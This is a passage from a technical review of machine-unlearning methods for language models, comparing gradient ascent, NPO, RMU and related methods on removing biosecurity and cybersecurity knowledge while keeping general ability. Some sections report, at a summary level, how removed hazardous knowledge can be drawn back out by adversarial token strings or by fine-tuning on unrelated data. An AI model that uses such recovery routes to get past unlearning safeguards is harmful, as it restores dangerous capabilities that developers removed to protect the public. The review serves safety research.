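Suppose the score starts at 0, so that the correct answer has probability 0.5 as in the table, and each step changes the score by 0.1 times the push. After 100 steps, the probability is about 0.0001 under GA and about 0.04 under NPO. After 1,000 steps, it is about 10⁻⁴³ under GA and 0.003 under NPO. Unlearning does not require a probability as low as GA's, and in a real model the extra 900 steps of GA would keep changing weights that other text depends on.

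The theorem applies only when there are no more forget examples than input features and the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so that unlearning one example barely affects the others. Passages of English are far from perpendicular. Distance in the theorem is also the change in the model's scores on the forget examples, and the setup includes no retain data. So the theorem shows only that NPO overshoots less on the forget set. To conclude that NPO also preserves utility, one has to assume that a larger overshoot causes more damage elsewhere.

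Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption on a synthetic classification task with 1,000 retain examples and 200 forget examples. They measured how far each unlearned model's predictions on the retain examples diverged from those of a retrained model. Under GA, the divergence kept growing, even with a retain term. Under NPO with a retain term, it rose slowly and then levelled off. Both kinds of method had come close to the retrained model on the forget examples by then, so the difference did not come from NPO forgetting too little. However, the model had only 128 trainable weights.

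Theory and practice also differ in the optimiser. Language-model unlearning commonly uses AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its gradients. Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW is insensitive to the scale of the loss. When the forget gradient shrinks, the steps become shorter only until the running average shrinks too, so the logarithmic rate need not hold. If there is a retain term, though, the direction of the steps also changes, because the retain gradient makes up a growing share of the total. This change in direction may be the bigger practical benefit of a shrinking forget gradient, and RMU would have it too.

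### How damage reaches other text

The size of the push doesn't determine which other knowledge suffers. For that, we need to compare the direction in which unlearning moves the weights with the direction that would hurt some other text. If L_u is the forget loss and R is the prediction loss on other text, then a small unlearning step of size η changes R by about

$$\Delta R \approx -\eta\; \nabla_\theta R \cdot \nabla_\theta L_u$$

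Wang and colleagues call the dot product on the right the gradient effect, or G-effect. A negative G-effect means the step makes predictions worse on that text. A good forget loss should have a G-effect that is strongly negative on the forget set and zero or more on everything else.

Suppose a model has two weights, and ordinary training on the forget text has the gradient (3, 4). GA's gradient is then (−3, −4), and its G-effect on the forget text is −25. On a related text with training gradient (4, 3), the G-effect is −24, almost the same. On a text with gradient (4, −3), it is zero. GA harms a text to the extent that learning the forget text would have helped with it, and almost any two passages of English share grammar and common words.

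Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, analyse what such overlap does when training combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, as GradDiff does. In one of their models, each feature of the data has its own weight, and forget and retain examples can share features. Take a feature that occurs in 100 of 1,000 retain examples and 5 of 100 forget examples, with a ridge penalty (which discourages large weights) of 0.1. Their formulas then give these values for the feature's weight:

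| Model | Weight |
|---|---|
| Original, trained on everything | 0.55 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.57 |
| Ascent and descent combined | 0.35 |

Retraining would raise the weight slightly, to 0.57, because the feature is rarer in the forget set than in the retain set. Gradient ascent lowers it by more than a third, to 0.35, because it penalises the feature wherever it appears in the forget set. This makes the model's predictions less confident on 100 retain examples. Stopping early doesn't help, because every step moves the weight further from its retrained value. Leaving the model alone would have been better.

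They also prove a limit that applies when the forget set is a random sample F of the training data. The retrained model never saw these examples, so it should do about as well on them as on any other new data:

$$P\big(\lvert \text{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{Acc}_F \rvert \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2|F|\varepsilon^2}$$

For 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance that the two accuracies differ by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. A method that drives accuracy on F far below test accuracy must therefore fail to match the retrained model. RMU would fail in the same way as gradient ascent, since it is also designed to ruin performance on the forget text. But the argument doesn't apply to hazardous knowledge, where the forget set is a narrow subject and the goal is random guessing.

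Their experiments used ResNet-9 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In most settings, GA with or without descent on the retain set either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. The exceptions included one forget set for which some runs combining ascent and descent improved forgetting without breaking the model. Those runs took about a quarter as much compute as full retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

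### What the G-effect shows for GA, NPO and RMU

Wang and colleagues computed G-effects for Llama-2-7B during unlearning on the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the authors. They compared the forget losses over about 60 steps, without any retain term.

GA's G-effect on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000, and its G-effect on other data followed almost the same curve at a similar scale. Both fell mostly between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20, the gain in forgetting could exceed the harm to other data. The effects were much larger in the early layers than in the middle and late ones, and Wang and colleagues infer that GA distorts general knowledge held there.

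The timing fits the 1 − p formula. A model fine-tuned to memorise TOFU's answers starts with p close to 1, so GA hardly pushes at first and reaches full strength only after the probabilities have fallen. But 1 − p never exceeds 1, so it can't explain the size of the effect. For GA, the forget-set G-effect is minus the squared length of the gradient, so −350,000 implies a gradient about 590 units long. Much of that length presumably comes from the logits growing more sensitive to the weights, as analysed in *Stable Forgetting*. Consistent with this, the G-effect of the output layer stayed large to the end of training, and Wang and colleagues suspect that training was rescaling this layer to lower the loss further.

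NPO's G-effects were far smaller than GA's and levelled off sooner. That alone is weak evidence that NPO does less damage, because multiplying a loss by ten multiplies its G-effects by ten, yet AdamW would take much the same steps. The ratio of harm to forgetting is more informative. Wang and colleagues judge that, with β at 1 or 2, NPO harms other data less than it affects the forget set, whereas GA affected both about equally.

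NPO's advantage comes partly from stopping early, which GA can imitate by multiplying each token's loss by a power of the token's probability. NPO also tends to give larger weights to examples that can be unlearned with little harm to other data. However, at β = 1, some of the examples that were most harmful to unlearn still received weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

RMU did badly in this test. Wang and colleagues placed the random target at layer 11, at layer 22 and just before the output, and found that forgetting harmed performance on other data, much as it did with GA. The last position made training unstable. Results also varied a lot between steering coefficients of 0, 1 and 5, and a bad choice could work against unlearning. Their explanation is that moving activations to a distant, meaningless point requires large changes to the weights.

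This is direct evidence against the idea that a fixed target limits damage by itself. But it doesn't test RMU as people normally use it, because Wang and colleagues removed the heavily weighted retain term to study the forget loss alone. With a KL retain term added, RMU preserved far more utility than GA on the larger TOFU tasks.

They tested RMU's retain term by combining it with NPO's forget loss. The retain term's G-effect was unstable, and a KL penalty on the output probabilities worked best. This is only weak evidence against RMU's way of protecting retain text, because they gave every retain term a weight of 1, far below RMU's usual 1,200.

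Researchers also disagree about which layer is best. Wang and colleagues recommend the middle of the network, but Dang and colleagues found that RMU failed in the middle and later layers of Zephyr-7B. These findings may not conflict, because the two experiments used different models, forget sets and coefficients, and only one had a retain term. At the least, they show that no single depth is safe for every model and coefficient.

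The G-effect ignores the curvature of the loss, so it is an approximation that holds for small steps. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that prediction loss can be a misleading measure of what a model knows.

### Why steered activations give unreliable answers

The proof by Dang and colleagues that RMU makes the logits on forget text partly random starts from an assumption. Unlearning has succeeded at layer ℓ, so that the activation of every forget token is

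$$h = c\,u + \epsilon$$

where ε is a small random error drawn from a normal distribution with variance η. Let g stand for all the layers above ℓ, and M for the matrix that turns the last activation into logits. The argument has three steps:

1. All forget tokens have the same activation apart from the error, so the next token no longer depends on the tokens before it.
2. The error is small, so g(c·u + ε) is approximately g(c·u) + Jε, where the matrix J contains the slopes of g at the point c·u.
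3. Multiplying a normally distributed error by fixed matrices gives another normal distribution, so

$$\text{logits} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(M g(c\,u),\; \eta\, M J J^\top M^\top\big)$$

The average logits, M g(c·u), are the same for every forget prompt, and any difference between prompts is noise.

Dang and colleagues interpret this as low confidence, which leads the model to give wrong or nonsensical answers. The theorem doesn't quite establish that, because if M g(c·u) strongly favoured one token, the model would confidently produce that token in reply to every forget prompt. Whether this happens depends on g, which they acknowledge is too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

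So they measured confidence instead. They gave Zephyr-7B 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, before and after RMU, and recorded the largest logit for each of the 30 tokens generated in reply. After RMU, these values were lower on average, less spread out and roughly normally distributed. This agrees with the theory, although the largest logit is an imperfect measure of confidence because only differences between logits affect probabilities. With two tokens, logits of 5 and 3 give the first token a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 3 and 1.

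The second measurement supports the assumption about activations. The cosine similarity between forget activations and u rose with the steering coefficient, and it was close to 1 for most of the text at c = 5 and c = 10. The alignment was weaker at c = 1 and c = 2, so the theorem probably describes those models less well.

They also argue that a larger c makes the logits more random, because the variance of c·u is c² times the variance of u. This argument is less convincing because u stays fixed during a run, so its variance describes differences between separate runs of RMU, not between prompts given to one unlearned model.

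Another of their experiments gives a better reason why c has to suit the layer. They added a fixed disturbance to the average activation on forget text and measured how strongly later parts of the network reacted. In Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, deeper layers reacted less. A target deep in the network should therefore need a larger c to cause the same disruption.

The theorem's main limitation for general utility is that it covers only forget tokens. A broken model that mapped every text to c·u, including recipes and arithmetic, would satisfy the assumption as well as a successfully unlearned one. The theorem plausibly explains why RMU removes knowledge, but not why it would leave other knowledge intact.

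### What a floor under the loss guarantees

There is a simple guarantee for any loss that can't go below zero. With very small steps of plain gradient descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. A loss that starts at L₀ can fall by at most L₀ in total, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how far the weights can travel:

$$\text{distance} \leq \sqrt{L_0\, T}$$

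Here T is the learning rate times the number of steps. Quadrupling T at most doubles the limit. GA has no such limit, because its loss can fall without bound.

For RMU, the retain loss starts at zero, so L₀ is the initial forget loss. When c is much larger than the original activations, L₀ is roughly c², and the limit grows in proportion to c. A large coefficient therefore permits much more change to the model, even though the loss still has a floor. Consistent with this, Dang and colleagues found that raising c on Zephyr-7B reduced WMDP accuracy further but also caused a significant drop on MMLU.

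NPO's loss can't go below zero either, so the same guarantee applies to it. If RMU preserves more of a model's general abilities than NPO when both have removed the same amount of the targeted knowledge, having a lower bound on the loss can't explain the difference.

The guarantee also limits only how far the weights move, and a short move in a bad direction can do a lot of harm. In the earlier 2×2 matrix example, the activation of a token in neither set moved far even though both of RMU's losses reached zero. The changed TruthfulQA answers in *Beyond Forgetting* are a similar side effect in real models, since the unlearning did not target those questions. A bounded forget loss keeps training from diverging, but something else has to protect unrelated knowledge, such as the retain loss or the small number of weights that RMU changes.

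## Experiments on hazardous knowledge: what happens to world knowledge

Theory does not settle whether RMU spares knowledge outside the forget set, so the evidence that it does comes mostly from experiments. Researchers usually remove knowledge of biological weapons and hacking from an open model, then use WMDP to test the removal and MMLU to test world knowledge. Random guessing gives a score of 25% on both tests.

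### The founding experiment

In an early comparison of this kind, published in 2024, Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open chat models, Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. They also tried three older methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU combines gradient ascent on forget text with training toward random outputs and a KL penalty on retain text. SCRUB alternates between moving the model's predictions away from the original model's on forget text and moving them back toward the original's on retain text. SSD (Selective Synaptic Dampening) shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget text than for the retain text, without using gradient ascent.

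The table gives MMLU and WMDP accuracy in per cent and the MT-Bench grade out of ten.

| Model and method | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 58.1 | 7.33 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 57.1 | 7.10 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 51.2 | 1.43 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 44.7 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 39.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 40.7 | 5.48 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
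| Yi-34B, original | 72.6 | 7.65 | 75.3 | 49.7 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 70.6 | 7.59 | 30.7 | 29.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 68.2 | 8.30 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 67.1 | 8.17 | 34.0 | 30.8 |

The original Zephyr-7B scored 38.7 points above chance on the biology questions. RMU removed 84% of that margin and lowered MMLU by one point. SCRUB removed 51% and lowered MMLU by 6.9 points, SSD removed 35% and lowered it by 17.4, and LLMU removed 11% and lowered it by 13.4. RMU is better at these settings even without comparing the methods at equal levels of forgetting, because it removed the most biology knowledge and lowered MMLU the least.

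LLMU's MT-Bench score of 1.00 is the lowest possible, yet it still answered 44.7% of MMLU correctly. SCRUB shows the same pattern, so both models could still choose correct multiple-choice answers to some extent after they had stopped writing usable replies. RMU lowered MT-Bench scores only slightly, by 0.23 points on Zephyr-7B, 0.06 on Yi-34B and 0.13 on Mixtral.

RMU may have only taught the model to fail questions like those in WMDP. Li and colleagues partly checked this with 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU.

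RMU also did somewhat better than its predecessor, CUT, on Yi-34B, the one larger model with results for both. CUT lowered MMLU by 3.9 points and MT-Bench by 0.54, while RMU lowered them by 2.0 and 0.06. The results come from different releases of WMDP and have slightly different baseline scores, but the MT-Bench gap is probably too large to be explained by these differences.

### How strong the first rivals were

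The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest, because Li and colleagues ran the rival methods only on Zephyr-7B. They cited the methods' poor results there as the reason for not running them on the larger models. The Yi-34B and Mixtral rows therefore show how much general ability those models lose under RMU, but not how much they would lose under another method.

The methods compared with RMU were also not the most relevant ones. GradDiff is missing, and NPO appeared a month later. SCRUB and SSD both come from image classification. Li and colleagues point out that SCRUB is known to do badly when most of the training samples behind the unwanted knowledge are unavailable, which is the normal situation with hazardous knowledge. Only LLMU descends directly from gradient ascent, and Li and colleagues cut its training excerpts to 200 characters, or roughly 50 tokens, while RMU's biology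 passages could run to 512 tokens. The short excerpts may be part of why LLMU forgot so little. It's harder to see how they would explain the 13 points of MMLU that LLMU lost, since longer excerpts would have given gradient ascent more text to act on.

Li and colleagues tuned the rival methods, trying 36 combinations of settings for LLMU, at least 18 for SCRUB and 36 for SSD. They also plotted WMDP against MMLU across a search of this kind, and their own method did best. But that plot used CUT, not RMU, and the first release of WMDP, which had 4,157 questions. It's reasonable to expect similar results for RMU, since the two methods perform similarly on Zephyr-7B, but the plot isn't direct evidence of this. The main results give only one RMU setting per model.

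### LLMU again, with different data

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, repeated the comparison of LLMU and RMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tuned each method with about ten training runs for each model and dataset, and stopped at the first checkpoint that scored below 20% on the forget questions, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. (Accuracy can fall below 25% because a reply that contains no answer counts as wrong.) For RMU on Zephyr-7B with WMDP, they instead used the model that Li and colleagues had released.

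On WMDP, RMU clearly did better. When LLMU removed biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B, MMLU fell from 65.1% to 51.2% and MT-Bench from 8.07 to 5.17. RMU removed more of that knowledge from the same model and preserved more of its general ability. The exact size of LLMU's loss is not very informative, though, because 51.2 and 5.17 are just above the minimums at which the search stopped, and more tuning might have found a better version.

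RMU's losses were larger than the original experiment suggested. MMLU and MT-Bench scores fell by more than 5% for both methods in every case except when RMU was used for WMDP on Zephyr-7B, the model that RMU's inventors had tuned themselves.

Doshi and Stickland's second task was to remove all knowledge of biology. The forget set was Wikipedia articles on biology, and the retain set was Wikipedia articles on history, physics and philosophy. RMU had no general advantage on this task. On Llama-3-8B it did worse than LLMU, lowering accuracy on the MMLU subjects outside biology from 64.1% to 54.6%, while LLMU lowered it to 60.7%. The two models had forgotten similar amounts of biology. LLMU answered 39.6% of the biology questions correctly and RMU 37.6% when each was tested with the rephrasing, translation or set of worked examples that helped it most.

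One possible explanation is the style of the text. In the WMDP set-up, RMU can distinguish the papers and code to be forgotten from the encyclopedia articles to be retained partly by their format. When both sets come from Wikipedia, they differ only in subject. The biology articles also included stray material such as biographies of biologists, which Doshi and Stickland left in on purpose, and RMU would have pushed activations on that text toward the random vector too.

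Their other measure favours RMU on both tasks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so lower is better. They measured it on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages:

| Model | Original | RMU, WMDP | LLMU, WMDP | RMU, biology | LLMU, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7.90 | 8.49 | 30,300 | 10.3 | 2.13 billion |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.6 | 16.5 | 25.7 | 38.6 | 2,870 |

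A perplexity of 2.13 billion corresponds to an average loss of about 21.5 per token, compared with 2.1 originally. A minority of tokens with probabilities near zero can raise the average this much, so the figure probably exaggerates how broken the model is in conversation. But the web pages were not in the forget set, so the damage has spread to other text, even in a model that passed the MMLU threshold.

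### GradDiff, ten seeds and a newer model

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, filled two of the gaps by including GradDiff and a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They chose settings that brought most WMDP scores fairly close to random guessing and averaged each result over ten random seeds. Their own method, RA², pulls activations on forget text toward those of similar retain text instead of toward a random vector.

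| Method | Zephyr-7B: biology | Cyber | MMLU | Qwen3-8B: biology | Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 76.2 | 50.7 | 72.9 |
| GA | 27.3 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 36.8 | 26.1 | 36.2 |
| GradDiff | 27.6 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 26.6 | 56.5 | 36.3 | 25.3 | 57.3 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 28.7 | 57.5 | 31.9 | 24.3 | 58.6 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 29.2 | 56.6 | 31.0 | 25.8 | 66.6 |

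Plain GA left Zephyr-7B barely better than guessing on MMLU, and overlong training doesn't seem to explain most of the loss. GA had the lowest WMDP average of the five methods on that model, but Ling and colleagues also ran it at gentler settings. MMLU was 34.2% when the WMDP average was 29.9%, and 36.9% when it was 31.6%. The second setting recovered only about 10 of the 31 MMLU points that GA had lost, even though it produced less forgetting than RMU.

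GA is a poor baseline for RMU, however, because RMU has a retain term and GA doesn't. Adding a retain term to GA, as GradDiff does, raised MMLU by 23.8 points on Zephyr-7B and 16.9 on Qwen3-8B, which closed about four fifths of the gap between GA and RMU on both models. A comparison with plain GA therefore mostly measures the value of having any retain term. RMU still scored 5.7 points higher than GradDiff on Zephyr-7B and 4.2 points higher on Qwen3-8B.

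The 5.7-point gap between the average MMLU scores of RMU and GradDiff on Zephyr-7B is uncertain because GradDiff's scores had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across seeds, compared with 0.3 for RMU. With ten runs, the standard error of GradDiff's average is about 2.3 points, so the gap is probably real. But if the runs were spread roughly normally, about one GradDiff run in five would beat RMU's average. A comparison with a single run per method could easily get the order wrong or find a gap of 15 points. RMU's consistency arguably matters as much to a developer as its higher average.

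(The published spread for RMU-LAT is not usable. Seven of its eight standard deviations are identical, to four decimal places, to those of another method in the same table, which looks like a copying error.)

*Unlearning That Lasts* proposed the other method, JensUn, as a way to forget while preserving utility. In the experiments by Ling and colleagues, it left Zephyr-7B at 24.0% on MMLU and Qwen3-8B at 26.1%, about what guessing would score, so it removed essentially all the knowledge MMLU tests. It seems more likely that the settings didn't suit JensUn than that JensUn always does this. The settings could also have suited other baselines poorly, with less visible effects.

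RMU preserved world knowledge much less well on Qwen3-8B than on Zephyr-7B. It lost 15.6 points of MMLU on Qwen3-8B, a third of the original model's margin over random guessing, compared with 5% of that margin on Zephyr-7B. Forgetting on Qwen3-8B was also incomplete, with biology accuracy still at 36.3% after RMU, compared with 29.1% after GradDiff. RMU removed more of the cybersecurity knowledge, but average accuracy across the two subjects was still about two points higher than with GradDiff. If RMU had been run until it matched GradDiff's forgetting, some of its 4.2-point lead in MMLU might have disappeared.

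RMU-LAT is closer to GradDiff in how much it forgets. On Qwen3-8B, its WMDP average was 28.1%, compared with 28.7% for GradDiff, and it kept 5.5 more points of MMLU. This suggests that a random target can preserve more general knowledge than GradDiff on this model at about equal forgetting. However, RMU-LAT also trains against an adversary, and these runs don't isolate the effect of that training.

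On Qwen3-8B, RA² forgot about as much as RMU-LAT and kept 66.6%, so removing the hazardous knowledge didn't require losing the other knowledge that RMU destroyed. Either the random target does more harm in this model than in Zephyr-7B, or the RMU settings were a bad fit. The second explanation is plausible because RMU is sensitive to the choice of layer and steering coefficient, and researchers have spent two years refining its settings for Zephyr-7B.

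### NPO, SimNPO and matched forgetting

GradDiff inherits gradient ascent's unbounded loss. NPO and SimNPO don't, which makes them the harder test for RMU.

Ling and colleagues report two quite different results for NPO on Zephyr-7B. With a KL penalty on retain text, NPO left MMLU at 58.5%, above RMU's 56.4% in the same set of runs, but it lowered the WMDP average only from 53.9% to 52.8%, so the model had forgotten hardly anything. In another configuration, NPO lowered WMDP to 29.9% and left MMLU at 54.2%. SimNPO reached 31.4% on WMDP and 52.5% on MMLU. RMU lowered the WMDP average to 27.0%, so it removed more hazardous knowledge than either of these and preserved more general knowledge.

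Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, found a similar order when they removed only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. RMU normally changes weights in just three layers, while output-loss methods often change the whole model, so RMU might do less harm simply because it changes fewer weights. This experiment controlled for that by having every method that trained the model change the same weights, one set of MLP matrices in each of three early layers. GA and NPO also both had a retain loss and a KL penalty, which makes this version of GA closer to GradDiff. RMU still scored higher on MMLU, with 56.0% compared with 52.4% for NPO and 50.9% for GA. The original model scored 56.8%. RMU's advantage therefore doesn't seem to come only from changing less of the model. The main reservation is that all the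 results come from a single random seed.

The same experiment shows that intervening on activations is not enough to preserve a model's general knowledge. Wang and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model is running. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it involves no training and has no retain loss. They took the vector from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into interpretable features, and chose a feature related to cyber threats. At the stronger of two settings, steering brought WMDP-Cyber to 27.1%, the same as RMU, but MMLU was 25.1%, no better than guessing.

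In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the result that fits least well with the others. They gave every method a retain term and used the implementations in OpenUnlearning, the shared code library by Dorna and colleagues. On Zephyr-7B, RMU scored 49.4% on MMLU, slightly below NPO at 50.1% and SimNPO at 50.5%. GradDiff was again well behind, at 44.4%. Two versions of gradient ascent that reweight individual tokens scored slightly higher than all of these, at 51.0% and 51.5%. One of them uses the probability weighting from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*.

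The next table lists the comparisons. The WMDP score is the simple average of the biology and cybersecurity scores, except for Gemma-2-2B, where it is the cybersecurity score alone. The last column is RMU's MMLU score minus the other method's.

| Model and source | Rival | WMDP, rival | WMDP, RMU | MMLU, rival | MMLU, RMU | RMU's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, Ling and colleagues | GA | 26.1 | 27.6 | 27.0 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
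| | GradDiff | 28.3 | 27.6 | 50.8 | 56.5 | 5.7 |
| | NPO | 29.9 | 27.0 | 54.2 | 56.4 | 2.2 |
| | SimNPO | 31.4 | 27.0 | 52.5 | 56.4 | 3.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, Yang and colleagues | GradDiff | 27.0 | 27.2 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 5.0 |
| | NPO | 28.6 | 27.2 | 50.1 | 49.4 | −0.7 |
| | SimNPO | 28.9 | 27.2 | 50.5 | 49.4 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues | GA with retain terms | 29.1 | 27.1 | 50.9 | 56.0 | 5.1 |
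| | NPO | 28.2 | 27.1 | 52.4 | 56.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Ling and colleagues | GA | 31.5 | 30.8 | 36.2 | 57.3 | 21.1 |
| | GradDiff | 28.7 | 30.8 | 53.1 | 57.3 | 4.2 |

RMU leads GradDiff, or GA with retain terms, by four to six points in all four experiments, which is quite consistent given how much the models and settings differ. The gap remains when forgetting is roughly matched. It also appears on the newer model, with the reservation that forgetting was incomplete there.

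RMU's lead over NPO and SimNPO is smaller and less certain. It ranges from about −1 to 4 points, and Yang and colleagues give uncertainties of around 2.5 points for each of their MMLU scores, so their results are best read as a tie. The remaining mismatches in forgetting mostly put RMU at a disadvantage. RMU had the lower WMDP score in all five comparisons with NPO or SimNPO, so exact matching would probably help it a little and might turn the two small deficits into small leads. None of these runs tested NPO or SimNPO on Qwen3-8B, where RMU did worst.

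The settings seem to matter more than the choice between RMU and NPO. In two of these experiments on Zephyr-7B, RMU reached almost the same WMDP average, 27.6% for Ling and colleagues and 27.2% for Yang and colleagues, but MMLU was 56.5% in the first and 49.4% in the second. The original models scored within half a point of each other on MMLU, so differences in how the teams ran the test can't account for the gap. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO also scored two to six points lower for Yang and colleagues, which suggests a cause common to all the methods, such as the training data or the length of training. RMU's score fell the most, by enough to erase its lead.

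All three papers propose a new method and use both RMU and the output-loss methods as baselines. The researchers had no stake in whether RMU beat NPO, which removes one source of bias, but they also had little reason to work to get the best results from either.

The effect of model size is also unclear. None of these comparisons tested an output-loss method on a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and Ling and colleagues say they stopped there because of limited resources. The only results for larger models come from the 2024 RMU paper, in which Yi-34B lost 2.0 points and Mixtral lost 1.1. Those losses are small, but RMU's 15.6-point loss on Qwen3-8B makes it risky to assume that a current model as large as those two would lose as little.

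## Tests of instruction following, reasoning and free-form answers

In the experiments on Zephyr-7B and Gemma-2-2B, RMU's lead over NPO on MMLU was always less than four points, and sometimes it had no lead. The gap can be far larger when the model has to write its answer. In the comparison with the largest gap, a model solved 90% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems after RMU and none after NPO, although its MMLU scores differed by only four points.

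### What a letter score leaves out

The table uses an invented multiple-choice question whose right answer is C. It shows the probabilities a model might give to the next token before and after unlearning that badly damages the model.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| "the" | 0.00 | 0.950 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 0.031 |

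The usual MMLU program compares only the four answer letters. C ranks highest of the four in both columns, so the program marks both models right. If asked to write text, the damaged model would almost certainly begin with "the" and quite possibly repeat it.

A letter score also requires only one prediction, based on text that a person wrote, while a written solution requires hundreds, each building on the model's own earlier words. A model with a 2% chance of derailing at each token would complete a one-letter answer 98% of the time and a 200-token solution less than 2% of the time.

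How much the scoring rule matters is clear from work by Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They took Zephyr-7B before unlearning, after RMU and after NPO, and measured how easily an added string of tokens could draw out the answers to WMDP questions. They counted success in three ways:

- The correct letter beats the other three letters.
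- The correct letter beats every other token in the vocabulary.
- The model writes out the text of the correct answer.

The damaged model in the table would pass under the first rule and fail under the other two. Feng and colleagues found both unlearned models only slightly more resistant than the original under the four-letter rule, but much more resistant under the whole-vocabulary rule. When the model had to write the answer, RMU made extraction harder, while NPO tended to make it easier than before unlearning. Which method appeared to forget better therefore depended on how they scored the answers.

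These results come from attacks on removed knowledge, so they don't rank the methods on general utility. But MMLU is normally scored with the four-letter rule, the most lenient of the three, and there is no reason to think this rule misses less damage on ordinary questions than on hazardous ones.

### Twelve methods, marked both ways

Fan and colleagues compared letter scores with written answers more widely than anyone else discussed here. They used twelve methods to remove biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with WikiText as the retain set. Five were output-loss methods: GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two versions of NPO designed to resist later retraining. Four worked on activations: RMU, representation rerouting, RMU-LAT and TAR. TAR, or tampering attack resistance, builds on RMU by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusting the weights to withstand it.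 The remaining three methods taught the model to refuse or to answer like a novice.

Each unlearned model got two utility scores. The multiple-choice score covers MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA, and the open-ended score covers IFEval and GSM8K.

NPO scored close to RMU on multiple-choice questions but far below it on open-ended ones. When Fan and colleagues weighed the average of both kinds of utility against forgetting, the activation methods generally did best, with RMU the strongest of them. The refusal methods came next, and the output-loss methods came last even though they generally produced the most forgetting.

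On Llama, RMU and NPO differ more on MMLU than "close" suggests. In a later part of the same study, which tests the effect of compressing the unlearned models, RMU starts at 60% on MMLU and NPO at 46%, with WMDP accuracy at 27% and 28%. Their multiple-choice averages can still be close, because a 14-point gap on one of three tests changes the average by less than five points. But MMLU alone would have revealed a good part of NPO's damage to this model.

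The pattern is cleaner on Qwen2.5-14B, where Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison for NPO and RMU only. All scores here are percentages.

| Measure | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, choosing a letter (lower is better) | 36 | 32 |
| WMDP, writing an answer (lower is better) | 28 | 34 |
| MMLU | 72 | 76 |
| MathQA | 51 | 53 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 90 |
| IFEval | 14 | 45 |

MathQA and GSM8K both consist of maths word problems. The NPO model picks the right option on half of the MathQA problems, nearly as often as the RMU model. It can't have lost all its arithmetic, so its zero on GSM8K most likely means that it can no longer write a complete solution. The table has no row for the original model, so it shows how far apart the two methods are but not how much RMU reduced the model's abilities. This matters most for IFEval, where a score of 45% could mean a small loss or a large one.

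RMU removed slightly more knowledge than NPO as measured by answer letters, but NPO removed more as measured by written answers. The written-answer measure checks whether the model's reply implies the answer the original model gave, so a model that writes nonsense will score well whatever it still knows. NPO's six-point lead on that measure may therefore reflect the same collapse. Jailbreaks also extract less of the hazardous knowledge from models treated with output-loss methods, and Fan and colleagues suspect this may be because those models write so badly.

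After fine-tuning on unrelated data, either arithmetic or one of two standard language-understanding tasks, the NPO model's WMDP score rose from 36% to between 53% and 70%, while the RMU model's stayed at 36% or below. The NPO model had lost its ability to write but evidently still held much of the hazardous knowledge it was supposed to forget. RMU hadn't erased the knowledge either, since retraining on forget text raised its score to 79%, compared with 69% for NPO.

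RMU's advantage in written answers shrinks in two places in this study, one of which is robustness training. TAR scored markedly lower than plain RMU on the open-ended tests, and Fan and colleagues conclude that making RMU more robust reduces its open-ended ability. They describe this drop for TAR, so it would be hasty to assume the same of RMU-LAT. Ling and colleagues found RMU-LAT slightly ahead of RMU on MMLU, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test and could miss a drop in open-ended ability.

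People often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. At four bits per weight, the RMU version of Llama fell from 60% to 56% on MMLU, while the NPO version stayed at 46%. The pattern was similar on GSM8K, where the activation and refusal methods lost accuracy and the output-loss methods lost hardly any. This stability is probably partly a floor effect, because a model that has already lost most of its ability to write solutions can't fall much further.

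### Why NPO's models stop writing

Fan and colleagues examined the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and concluded that NPO unlearns by collapsing them so much that it ruins the model's writing.

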